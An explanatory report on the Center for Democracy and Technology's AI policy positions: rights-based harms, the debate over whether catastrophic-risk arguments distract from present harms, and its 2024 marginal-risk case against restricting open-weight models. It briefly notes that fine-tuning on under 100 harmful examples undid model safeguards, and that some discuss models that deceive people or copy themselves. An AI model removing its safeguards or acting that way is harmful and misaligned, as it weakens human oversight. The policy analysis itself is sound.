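# The Center for Democracy and Technology on AI risk: its theory of change, its view of catastrophic-risk arguments, and its position on frontier-model regulation

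## What CDT is and how it tries to change AI policy

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit advocacy organization in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. It was founded in 1994, according to the Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, which also lists two grants from the foundation to CDT worth $1.95 million. Its subjects include AI, privacy, government surveillance, free expression and elections. Alexandra Reeve Givens, its president and chief executive, speaks for it before Congress and the White House. In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2026), she told a House committee that CDT does original research, advises federal and state policymakers on bills and regulations, writes materials for groups such as workers and school administrators, and presses companies directly to protect their users.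 CDT cannot compel anyone, so it has to get officials, judges or companies to act.

Some of the companies CDT puts pressure on also help fund it. According to its *Financials* page, CDT's unaudited US income in 2024 was about $10.5 million. Foundations gave 56 percent of that and corporations 24 percent, with the rest coming from events, court settlements, individuals and donated legal work. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. CDT's stated policy is that donors have "no influence or control" over its projects or priorities, including what its reports conclude. CDT has an interest in saying this, and a donor list isn't enough to tell whether it is true. CDT's record of opposing measures that would benefit companies like its donors is a better test.

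In October 2023 CDT added a technical team, the AI Governance Lab. According to CDT's *U.S. Newsletter* of that month, the Lab would work with AI companies, support other public-interest advocates and guide policymakers on standards and good practice. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* lists the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment among its funders. Miranda Bogen, the founding director, and Kevin Bankston, the senior advisor, had both worked at Meta. Bogen wanted to move the debate about AI regulation from high-level concepts to how to put them into practice, according to *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

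### Judging systems by people's rights

CDT takes a rights-based approach, judging an AI system by its effect on people's legal rights, such as equal treatment, privacy and due process. Givens (2023), in *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee*, described what this approach would require of government. The committee, a panel of outside experts who advise the federal government, had published a first report with many recommendations about staff, resources and coordination. Givens welcomed these but wanted the committee to say more about substance, and in particular to endorse the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document on the protections people should have when automated systems affect them. She valued the Blueprint for tying AI governance to "concrete expectations to protect people's substantive rights." She also wanted agencies to have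 methods for deciding whether to use AI for a task at all.

Under this approach, how a system is used in a particular case matters much more than how advanced it is. A crude program that cuts off someone's income does more damage to their rights than a sophisticated one that drafts emails, so CDT's leading examples often involve simple technology.

*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), delivered to a Senate committee on March 8, describes one example from Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. The system wrongly classified between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent, partly because of errors in how it linked databases. Low-income applicants then had money taken from their wages and bank accounts, which drove some of them into bankruptcy.

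The right at stake was due process, which entitles people to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a government decision before it takes something from them. Givens put forward the remedies that advocates had sought for such systems. Agencies would give people a rapid appeal to a human before garnishing their wages, tell the public how they develop and monitor these tools, and change how they buy them. Michigan announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, after seven years of litigation, which was too late to undo bankruptcies that an appeal before the first deduction might have prevented.

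Courts had already accepted the due process argument in related cases, which supports CDT's position more strongly than news reports of a malfunction would. A 2020 CDT report examined rulings from Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia on tools that states used to administer home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Disabled people had lost funding for care they needed to live independently. The courts found due process violations because the tools contained errors, officials could not explain the results, and people had no adequate human review or appeal.

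CDT takes the same approach to private companies, including in hiring. Givens told the senators about a researcher who answered an English-language automated video interview in German and was still rated a 73 percent personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the vendor explained that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from the researcher's voice. Intonation varies with age, gender, nationality and disability, so such a tool may discriminate illegally. It may also be useless to the employer who bought it. CDT relies heavily on this second point because it gives businesses their own reason to want testing.

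### From a documented harm to a law

Taken together, Givens's 2023 statements imply a sequence of steps, each of which requires someone other than CDT to act. First, someone documents a harm and applies existing law to it. Agencies then turn what was learned into guidance and purchasing rules, technical bodies develop the measurements and documents needed for enforcement, and Congress legislates.

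Evidence of how AI tools affect people can be hard to get. Job applicants, for example, often do not know that an AI tool is scoring them, so the evidence tends to come from lawsuits, journalists and occasional outside audits. CDT fills some of the gap with surveys. In its polling on the 2024–25 school year, a quarter of teachers at schools that use software to monitor students' online activity said they knew of a student whom law enforcement had contacted as a result. Givens cited this finding to the House committee. It shows that such contact is not rare, but it does not measure the share of students affected, since several teachers may have the same student in mind.

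Existing laws can apply to AI even though the technology is new. Givens argued to the Senate that a company that misrepresents how well its AI product works may be committing an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and that a tool that disproportionately affects a legally protected group (a "disparate impact") may violate civil rights statutes. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, whose résumé screener automatically rejected applicants over 55 or 60. CDT can make the legal argument for such cases, but it has no enforcement power and depends on agencies being willing to bring them.

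Guidance and procurement came next, and in 2023 this was where CDT saw its best opening. On July 12 of that year Givens (2023), in *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights*, asked Vice President Kamala Harris for three steps, all within the administration's own power. (She also warned that attention to the long-term risks of highly capable models could distract from harms already under way.)

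1. **A policy for the government's own AI.** It would cover everything that federal agencies develop, buy, use or fund, with the AI Bill of Rights as its basis. No agency would buy a tool without rigorous assessment of its safety, effectiveness, discriminatory effects and risks to privacy. Givens expected state and local governments to copy the model.
2. **Directives on specific harms.** Her main example was discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act already forbids it, and new rules could spell out how grant recipients must show that they comply when they use AI. She also suggested directives on hiring and management technology used by federal contractors, and more resources against fraud.
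3. **Guidance and enforcement aimed at companies.** Agencies would act in their own sectors without waiting for Congress, perhaps with a task force and shared technical infrastructure to help them.

Agencies produced guidance of the kind CDT wanted. The EEOC explained in 2023 how employers should check AI hiring tools for discriminatory effects, and the Labor Department published advice on AI and workers' well-being in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this CDT caused. The EEOC had begun its AI initiative in 2021, and Givens herself described White House guidance for federal agencies as an opportunity that already existed.

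Legislation came last in the sequence. Givens pointed the Senate committee to the Algorithmic Accountability Act and to a provision of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved almost unanimously the year before. These proposals would require developers of AI for high-risk settings to disclose how their tools work, test them, and give the analysis to an outside regulator. Neither bill had become law when she spoke.

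### Why a disclosure needs a reader

The AI Governance Lab handles the fourth link, measurement and documentation, but CDT had encountered poor documentation before the Lab existed. HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, had published a statement meant to explain its AI. Matthew Scherer of CDT examined it in September 2022 and found that the competencies HireVue claimed to measure were not tied to the duties of particular jobs. An employer could not tell from the statement whether the product would pick a good warehouse supervisor, for example.

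New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, was supposed to make employers notify applicants about automated hiring tools and publish bias audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in the law's first five months. Only 5 percent had provided audits and 3 percent had provided notices, though other evidence suggested that far more of them used such tools. Givens called the law ineffectual. Employers decide whether it covers their software, so an applicant who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to disclose. The applicant also lacks the information to challenge the employer's decision.

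A disclosure therefore has to fit a decision that its reader can make. A school administrator choosing software needs to know how it performed in tests and whether the vendor adapted it for children. CDT wrote an eight-part rubric for this information and in 2025 applied it to more than 100 school products that incorporate AI. It found little public information, especially about testing and fitness for schools. A rejected job applicant needs the reason for the rejection and a way to contest it. Regulators need records they can compare across companies, which requires agreed methods of measurement. In 2023 Givens wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to develop such methods. She also wanted repeated audits where organizations use a tool, because one company typically builds it and many others deploy it in different conditions.

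The Lab's own projects address the same difficulty. CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a report on AI assurance, the young field of checking that AI works as intended, according to CDT's August 2025 email *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise*. The Lab has also asked developers of advanced models to let outsiders see more of their safety training. In January 2026, CDT published a report on an international reporting framework for AI companies. According to CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter*, the report examined who reads the companies' disclosures and what information those readers want. These are the right questions to ask, though they are awkward for an organization that has called for transparency for years.

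### The federal route after January 2025

All three steps that Givens proposed to Harris relied on the executive branch, so they were quick to take and easy to reverse. Givens told the House Committee on Education and Workforce on January 14, 2026, that the AI guidance from the EEOC, the Justice Department and the Labor Department had disappeared from the agencies' websites during 2025. The National Labor Relations Board's general counsel rescinded a memo on electronically monitoring workers. The Education Department made such deep layoffs that complaints piled up, and it tried to rehire civil rights lawyers it had dismissed.

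The route remained partly open. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office still told federal agencies to consult the public about their uses of AI, and Givens cited this as a standard schools should meet. Title VI and the Americans with Disabilities Act still forbid what they forbade in 2023, and people can still go to court. But the middle steps of the sequence, in which officials explain the law to companies and then enforce it, weakened.

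In a February 2026 interview with Washingtonian, *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says*, Givens described the agencies that protect consumers and workers as "under sustained attack" and said that CDT was putting effort into companies, state governments and public education. CDT argues to companies that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. This argument is sound where the user is the customer, but much weaker in hiring or public benefits, where the people the system judges did not choose it and cannot take their business elsewhere. CDT's school survey also suggests that the argument has limited force, since most of the information was still missing even though industry associations had urged their members to be open about AI.

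States can impose duties, so they are the closer substitute for federal agencies. Givens's House testimony commended Colorado's AI Act and new California regulations, both of which require transparency and testing in high-risk settings. This route depends on the federal government not preempting state laws. Congress had already twice rejected a moratorium on state AI laws when the White House turned to an executive order. A CDT staff member told the *New York Times* that a president "cannot pre-empt state laws through an executive order, full stop," according to CDT's *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025).

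Givens also asked Congress for more than she had in 2023. Under her proposals, employers could use AI in employment decisions only where it clearly measures someone's ability to do the essential parts of the job. They would have to explain adverse decisions, and independent auditors would assess the tools before deployment and regularly afterward. She also wanted Congress to make the Education Department enforce existing privacy and civil rights laws.

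By September 2026, CDT was defending laws it had once hoped agencies would extend to AI. It joined the AI Now Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in a letter against Section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, a bill before the Senate. The section would create "AI Innovation Labs," through which companies could obtain exemptions from consumer protection laws for AI in their financial services. According to CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*, the exemptions would put consumers' privacy, financial security and access to financial opportunities at greater risk. The letter is also relevant to CDT's independence, because CDT's donors in 2024 included Visa, American Express and Intuit, which all sell financial services. The letter does not show what those companies thought of the section.

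Democrats' sweeping gains in the November 2026 midterm elections may reopen the legislative route. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, asked Givens what would endure from the results. She named voters' sense that neither the economy nor the government works for them, and their wish for concrete action. She expected both to shape how advocates argue for AI rules. In the same discussion, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen also saw an opening in Congress but thought its direction was "very much up for grabs."

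## Whether long-term risks distract from present harms

CDT argued for putting present harms first in two short passages from the summer of 2023. In the first, on June 13, Givens told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that while many people were discussing AI's long-term existential risks, there were "concrete issues" on which Congress could act right away. One of her two subjects was police use of face recognition. A Georgia jail had held a man for six days because a system misidentified him, and police in several Florida cities had used the technology to catalog people at peaceful civil rights protests. Givens gave the senators a list of rules they could enact without settling any question about future AI, including a warrant requirement and a ban on arresting someone solely because of a match.

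A month later, at the July 12 meeting with Vice President Harris, Givens warned that interest in generative AI, or in what very advanced models might do one day, could draw attention away from AI's present effects on Americans. She asked the administration to keep up its momentum on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too." She worried that older systems, such as those that score job applicants or cut off benefits, would drop off the agenda when a newer subject arrived. She can't have meant that every potential distraction was unimportant, because her June testimony had also covered generative AI and elections.

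People who call long-term risk a distraction may mean that AI is already hurting people, that officials have limited attention, or that long-term risk is not worth addressing at all. CDT made the first two claims. It did not make the third in either passage, and its later work is hard to reconcile with it. According to a CDT newsletter, by about January 2025 the AI Governance Lab belonged to the consortium around the federal AI Safety Institute and was working on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This doesn't show that CDT thought catastrophe likely, since it may have joined partly to make sure that somebody there spoke for civil rights.

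CDT's Givens had asked for present harms to stay on the agenda, but Janet Haven, the executive director of the research institute Data & Society, wanted them ranked first. She told a Senate forum on December 6 that doomsday scenarios should not distract Congress from legislating on the harms Americans suffer today (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). She accepted that such a scenario was possible and "important to take into account." But she saw no empirical evidence that justified making it lawmakers' main concern, and she argued that hypothetical AI threats can be neither proved nor disproved.

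Haven's statement contains a tension, since she also praised researchers for testing whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons. She valued these tests because they helped the researchers understand how a model might threaten safety. If tests can do that, at least some claims about catastrophic AI can be checked.

Other critics add an argument about motive. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Givens made no such accusation in 2023. The accusation wouldn't settle much, since a risk is no smaller because the person warning about it stands to profit.

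### The case for acting on long-term risks now

The obvious reply to CDT is that a small chance of an enormous harm can matter more than the certainty of a lesser one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, addresses severity in response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that often campaigns on the same harms as CDT, objects that such arithmetic gives false precision to a guess and draws attention to imagined catastrophes. The complaint about the number is fair, because nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. But that uncertainty doesn't justify dropping the subject, which would require confidence that the chance is tiny.

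Some harms also cannot be undone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's existence, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Present harms can be irreversible too, as they were for the benefit applicants who went bankrupt in Michigan. But the state could still pay a settlement, and other states could learn from the mistake. CDT usually starts from a documented harm and works toward a law, an approach that cannot address a harm that nobody survives.

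Finally, the two kinds of harm may have the same causes. Brauner and Chan volunteered to help draft and gather signatures for a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they blamed present and future harms on developers' inability to make systems reliably do what they intend, and on competition combined with weak accountability. One of their examples was an algorithm meant to allocate health care by need. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal would be the same kind of design failure, with worse consequences.

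Brauner and Chan wanted independent auditors to examine AI companies, which is close to what CDT was asking for. They conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and the overlap is fairly limited. Their proposal for government monitoring of large computing clusters would not help a rejected job applicant, nor would a right to appeal benefits decisions help keep an advanced system under control.

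### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be. The exact questions varied between experiments.

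The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In February they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18, though the June result was weaker and no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

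One result did suggest distraction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The effect did not reappear in June and was probably noise, although the June experiment was not an exact repeat because all of its participants were American, while half of those in May were British.

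These experiments are good evidence about public concern, but CDT was talking to senators and a vice president. Survey participants can rate every risk as serious, while a committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. Reading five headlines once is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

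Warnings of extinction also seem unlikely to draw enough public attention to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the strongest themes for mobilizing them and existential risk was the weakest.

The evidence on whether long-term risks distract officials and companies consists mostly of examples. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk) broke the distraction argument into premises and checked each against events. They noted that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported, but allowed that some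 trade-offs were real. For instance, cleaning a model's training data to reduce bias might do little about existential risk.

These examples show that politicians can attend to both, but not what the same politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had been talking about extinction. CDT's warning was about that difference. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on one day in October 2026, a House Democrat floated draft legislation to help people sue over AI harms and a senior Senate Democrat unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" risks. This example has the same limitation as evidence.

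The European code of practice may be a case of crowding out. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, complained in April 2025 that the third draft had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and violations of privacy. But this was a draft, and CAIDP complained that it had also gutted the transparency requirements. That looks more like a general wish to ask less of companies than a preference for addressing catastrophic risk. CDT's 2023 warning was a reasonable guess about how institutions behave, but nobody has yet produced good evidence for it.

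### The sociotechnical view of safety

In *Applying Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Governance in Practice*, a guide CDT published in May 2024, Bogen and Winecoff (2024) ask developers to look at a system together with the people and institutions around it. They write that sociotechnical harms "are not distinct from safety considerations," so the guide does not treat present harms and safety as rival subjects. On this view, a biased hiring tool is a safety failure, and so is a dangerous model released because the team that built it never spoke to the team that reviews products.

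Bogen and Winecoff give the example of a hospital team building an AI model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A purely technical test would measure how often the model flags the right patients. The team also mapped how the tool would fit into clinical care and learned that nurses were critical to making it work. Even an accurate alert won't help a patient if the nurse who receives it has no time to read it or no authority to act on it, and an accuracy score doesn't measure either problem. Bogen and Winecoff therefore recommend interviews, observation of people at work and the study of past cases alongside quantitative measures.

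*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a letter by academics in *Science*, had already made a broader claim, that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. The approach is easiest to defend for current dangers, because researchers can interview nurses about a tool that is going into their ward but can't observe how people would respond to a system nobody has built. On catastrophic risk, CDT's methods have most to offer in studying the laboratories that would build such a system, including who has the power to stop a release.

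A wider definition of safety doesn't create more money or staff, though. An AI company that fully accepts the guide still has to decide how many people will test its models for discrimination and how many will test whether the models help users make bioweapons.

### How far the two camps have converged

The two sides had a political reason to stop quarreling. In an op-ed summarized by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold warned that while "doomers" and "ethicists" attacked each other, technology companies and investors were preparing to oppose any practical controls.

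Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seem to be moving closer together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, using software that measures how similar texts are in meaning. The comparison covered only the titles and abstracts. Similarity rose over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some of this increase may be stylistic, since AI writing tools make all papers sound more alike.

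AI ethics and AI safety researchers now both worry about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and systems that nobody can explain, but they often want different things from the same remedy. Ethics researchers tend to want an explanation that a person can use to contest a decision, while safety researchers more often want to see inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. Only safety researchers pay much attention to systems that improve themselves or collude with each other, and only ethics researchers pay much attention to algorithmic management at work or to people who have no recourse against an automated decision. CDT's due process work centers on that last problem, so CDT can't count on safety researchers to take it up.

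Advocacy groups' positions have shifted as well. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter urging the Senate to adopt binding standards for advanced AI, described in the letter as posing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks." Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed it alongside groups founded to work on AI safety. CDT is not listed among the signatories. There could be many reasons for that, including disagreement with the letter's demands.

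In its most recent statement on the question, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT warned that a badly designed scheme for outside assessment of AI systems could overlook "the most consequential mechanisms of risk," neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It now treats missing a major risk and missing an everyday harm as failures of the same scheme. CDT still holds a narrower version of its 2023 concern about distraction. In a companion explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

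This version of the distraction claim is much easier to check than the one Givens put to Harris, because a bill or contract states what the assessor must examine. An assessor hired to test whether a model helps people make weapons will not examine how it ranks job applicants unless the bill or contract requires it.

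## How much evidence of catastrophic risk CDT asks for

CDT and advocates focused on catastrophic risk have also disagreed about how strong the evidence of a danger must be before the government restricts a technology. CDT (2024) addressed this question in a March 27 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president. An October 2023 executive order had required the agency to study open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Some advocates wanted limits on publishing the most capable of these models because they feared that terrorists, hackers or the models themselves could do harm on a huge scale.

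CDT thought open models had large benefits and opposed broad restrictions on them. It argued that, before making policy, the government needed "meaningful evidence" of how likely and how severe the added danger from these models was. CDT found that nobody had yet made an adequate case that existing or imminent open models posed a substantial added danger.

### The marginal-risk test

CDT's measure was marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little if a textbook explains it just as well. CDT took its test from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had published a month earlier. The test has six steps. Applied to a terrorist group that might use an open model to plan a biological attack, they run as follows:

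1. Name the threat, including who would use the model and for what.
2. Work out what the group could do without the model, using search engines, scientific papers or other software.
3. List the defenses that already exist, such as disease surveillance.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the danger, ideally by comparing people who have it with people who don't.
5. Ask what new defenses society could add, such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
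6. State the assumptions, for example that attackers lack knowledge and not equipment.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on the risks of open models was missing several of these steps, and CDT agreed. In its own filing, CDT compared open models with the internet, with small specialized models already in circulation, and with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

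CDT compared open and closed models mainly by their safeguards. Researchers had found that extra training on fewer than 100 harmful examples undid most of the safeguards in both Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one from OpenAI. CDT concluded that fragile safeguards did not clearly distinguish open models from closed ones.

CDT did concede one important difference, which is that publishers have less control over open models after release. When people used a Microsoft tool to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, Microsoft could change its filters. The publisher of an open model can't do this for copies that other people hold. CDT wrote that "there is no way to rescind the publication of an open model" on the open web, and no way for the publisher to monitor its users consistently.

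Another weakness of the test, which CDT did not address, is that its result depends on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts, points out that small marginal risks can add up (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If each new open model raised the danger by 5 percent over the one before, ten releases would raise it by 63 percent, but a regulator who always compared the next model with the last one would see only minor increases and never find a reason to act.

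### Two small trials on biological weapons

For the fourth step, CDT relied on two trials published in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of them, run for the research institute RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks, each person working up to 80 hours. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023.

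Four biologists and four security specialists scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's final score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational feasibility scores (the square root of their product), so good logistics could only partly make up for bad biology. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 64 percent of the time.

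OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the other trial, which had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half used only the internet and half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version would answer dangerous questions that the public version refused. Everyone worked through five research tasks, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

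According to CDT, both studies concluded that the models' information was essentially similar to what people could find on the internet. This is a fair account of the RAND trial but not of OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that access to its unrestricted model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats." It also disclosed, in a note that CDT's summary left out, that the gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

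A null result from a small trial can rule out a large effect, but it can't show that there is no effect. The figures Mouton and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so their results are consistent with models making plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point gain would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means multiple flaws. The trial is therefore decent evidence that chatbots of mid-2023 could not turn poor plans into workable ones, but it provides little evidence about moderate help and none about later models.

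It is also an imperfect test of open models, because users can remove an open model's refusals. One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. In OpenAI's trial, the group whose model did not refuse gained more, though that group also knew more biology.

OpenAI also noted that its trial could detect only very large effects and that the usual statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms. When the question is whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm. CDT was wrong to treat the lack of statistical significance as reassuring, because a warning system should give priority to catching real effects.

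CDT's argument was weaker for chemical and nuclear weapons, because it relied on an assumption of safety even though CDT asked others for evidence of danger. CDT acknowledged that there was no comparable public research on either, but said it would be reasonable to assume that the results would resemble those for biology.

CDT's stronger argument about weapons was that attackers need laboratories, materials and practical skill as well as information, so better instructions might not lead to more attacks. CDT cited a biosecurity researcher at the Future of Life Institute who had concluded that poorly resourced groups could not produce a biological weapon. CDT therefore favored controls on laboratories and suppliers, and early detection of outbreaks. These measures would be worth having whether an attacker got information from an open model, a closed one or a library, and better detection would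 also help against natural diseases.

### Hacking and rogue AI in the 2024 filing

CDT called the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks "under-evidenced." Microsoft and OpenAI had studied how attackers used their models and found incremental changes but no particularly novel attacks. CDT also expected defenders to gain from the same abilities, since a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner patch it. It argued that policymakers could not assume attackers would gain more than defenders, though it did not claim that defenders would gain more.

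CDT was most skeptical about what it called emergent risks, meaning models that deceive people, copy themselves or act against human aims. It wrote that "more and better articulation and proof of risk" was most necessary here. Philosophers had made the main arguments years before modern language models existed, and CDT thought the arguments had not changed much since. Papers on the subject tended to offer scenarios instead of specific facts. CDT read scholars' numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophe as expressions of belief, not measurements. It also asked how a rogue model would gain control of the physical assets needed to do great harm.

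Some researchers had argued that models acquire abilities in sudden jumps, so a dangerous ability might appear without warning. CDT replied that the jumps could come from how people scored the tests. If a problem has ten steps and only a fully correct answer counts, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves about 11 percent of such problems, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time solves about 60 percent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. This is a good reply to the claim about sudden jumps, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself, because an ability that improves smoothly and fast can still reach a dangerous level before anyone has prepared for it.

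CDT said that even a very low risk might deserve attention if the harm would be great enough, but it would not accept the possibility of such harm as grounds for broad restrictions.

### The cost of waiting for proof

The obvious objection is that proof may come too late. If the first clear evidence that an open model helps terrorists is an attack, the model will already be on thousands of computers. A government can lift a mistaken delay later, though research and business will be lost in the meantime, but it can't reverse a mistaken release, as CDT's own concession about published weights implies.

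Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Evidence about weapons is especially slow to gather, because a realistic experiment may break national security laws or weapons treaties. Researchers often test people on harmless substitute tasks instead, then argue about how well the results apply to real weapons.

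Irreversibility alone can't justify a ban, though, because publishing a harmless model is irreversible too. The greater the burden a measure imposes, the more proof it should need. Stopping everyone from publishing a kind of model needs a good deal of proof, while requiring developers to report their test results needs much less. CDT already leaned this way in its filing, where it said it could not rule out that some future open model would create a serious added risk and asked the government to begin building ways to notice if one did.

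By April 2025, CDT's main concern had become that the necessary evidence would develop too slowly unless policymakers acted. In comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, CDT praised the draft for avoiding "speculative or purely theoretical concerns," as it might have done a year earlier. But it also endorsed the draft's view that evidence-based policy should not be "purely reactive." It argued that researchers and the public knew too little about what AI companies were doing, and even less about the systems those companies might build in the next few years.

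CDT's answer was evidence-seeking policy, or targeted rules that produce the information regulators lack. Such rules could require companies to disclose how they tested a model or report serious incidents. CDT wanted the public to see test results before a model's effects spread, since those effects "may be both consequential and irreversible." It also noted that companies have more reason to withhold information as their models improve, because delaying a lucrative product loses them more money and revealing a hazardous ability hurts their reputation more.

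In 2024 CDT mostly used the lack of evidence to argue against restrictions, but in 2025 it used it to argue for disclosure rules. The two positions are compatible, and they differ partly because the federal agency had asked for advice on limiting open models, while the California draft focused on transparency. The 2025 comments neither repeat nor withdraw CDT's earlier judgments that the dangers of biological weapons, hacking and rogue AI were unproven.

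Regulators can use evidence-seeking rules to learn what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. CDT described the threshold for action as "material marginal risk," a term too vague to settle the question. OpenAI had the same problem after its trial, and admitted that it did not know how large an improvement in people's scores would be dangerous. Unless officials set a threshold in advance, each new finding can become a reason to ask for another study.

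### The 2024 judgments against later evidence

Later evidence counts against CDT's claim that models add little to what the internet offers on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In another trial, models without safeguards gave people substantial help beyond what the internet alone provided on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Several major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

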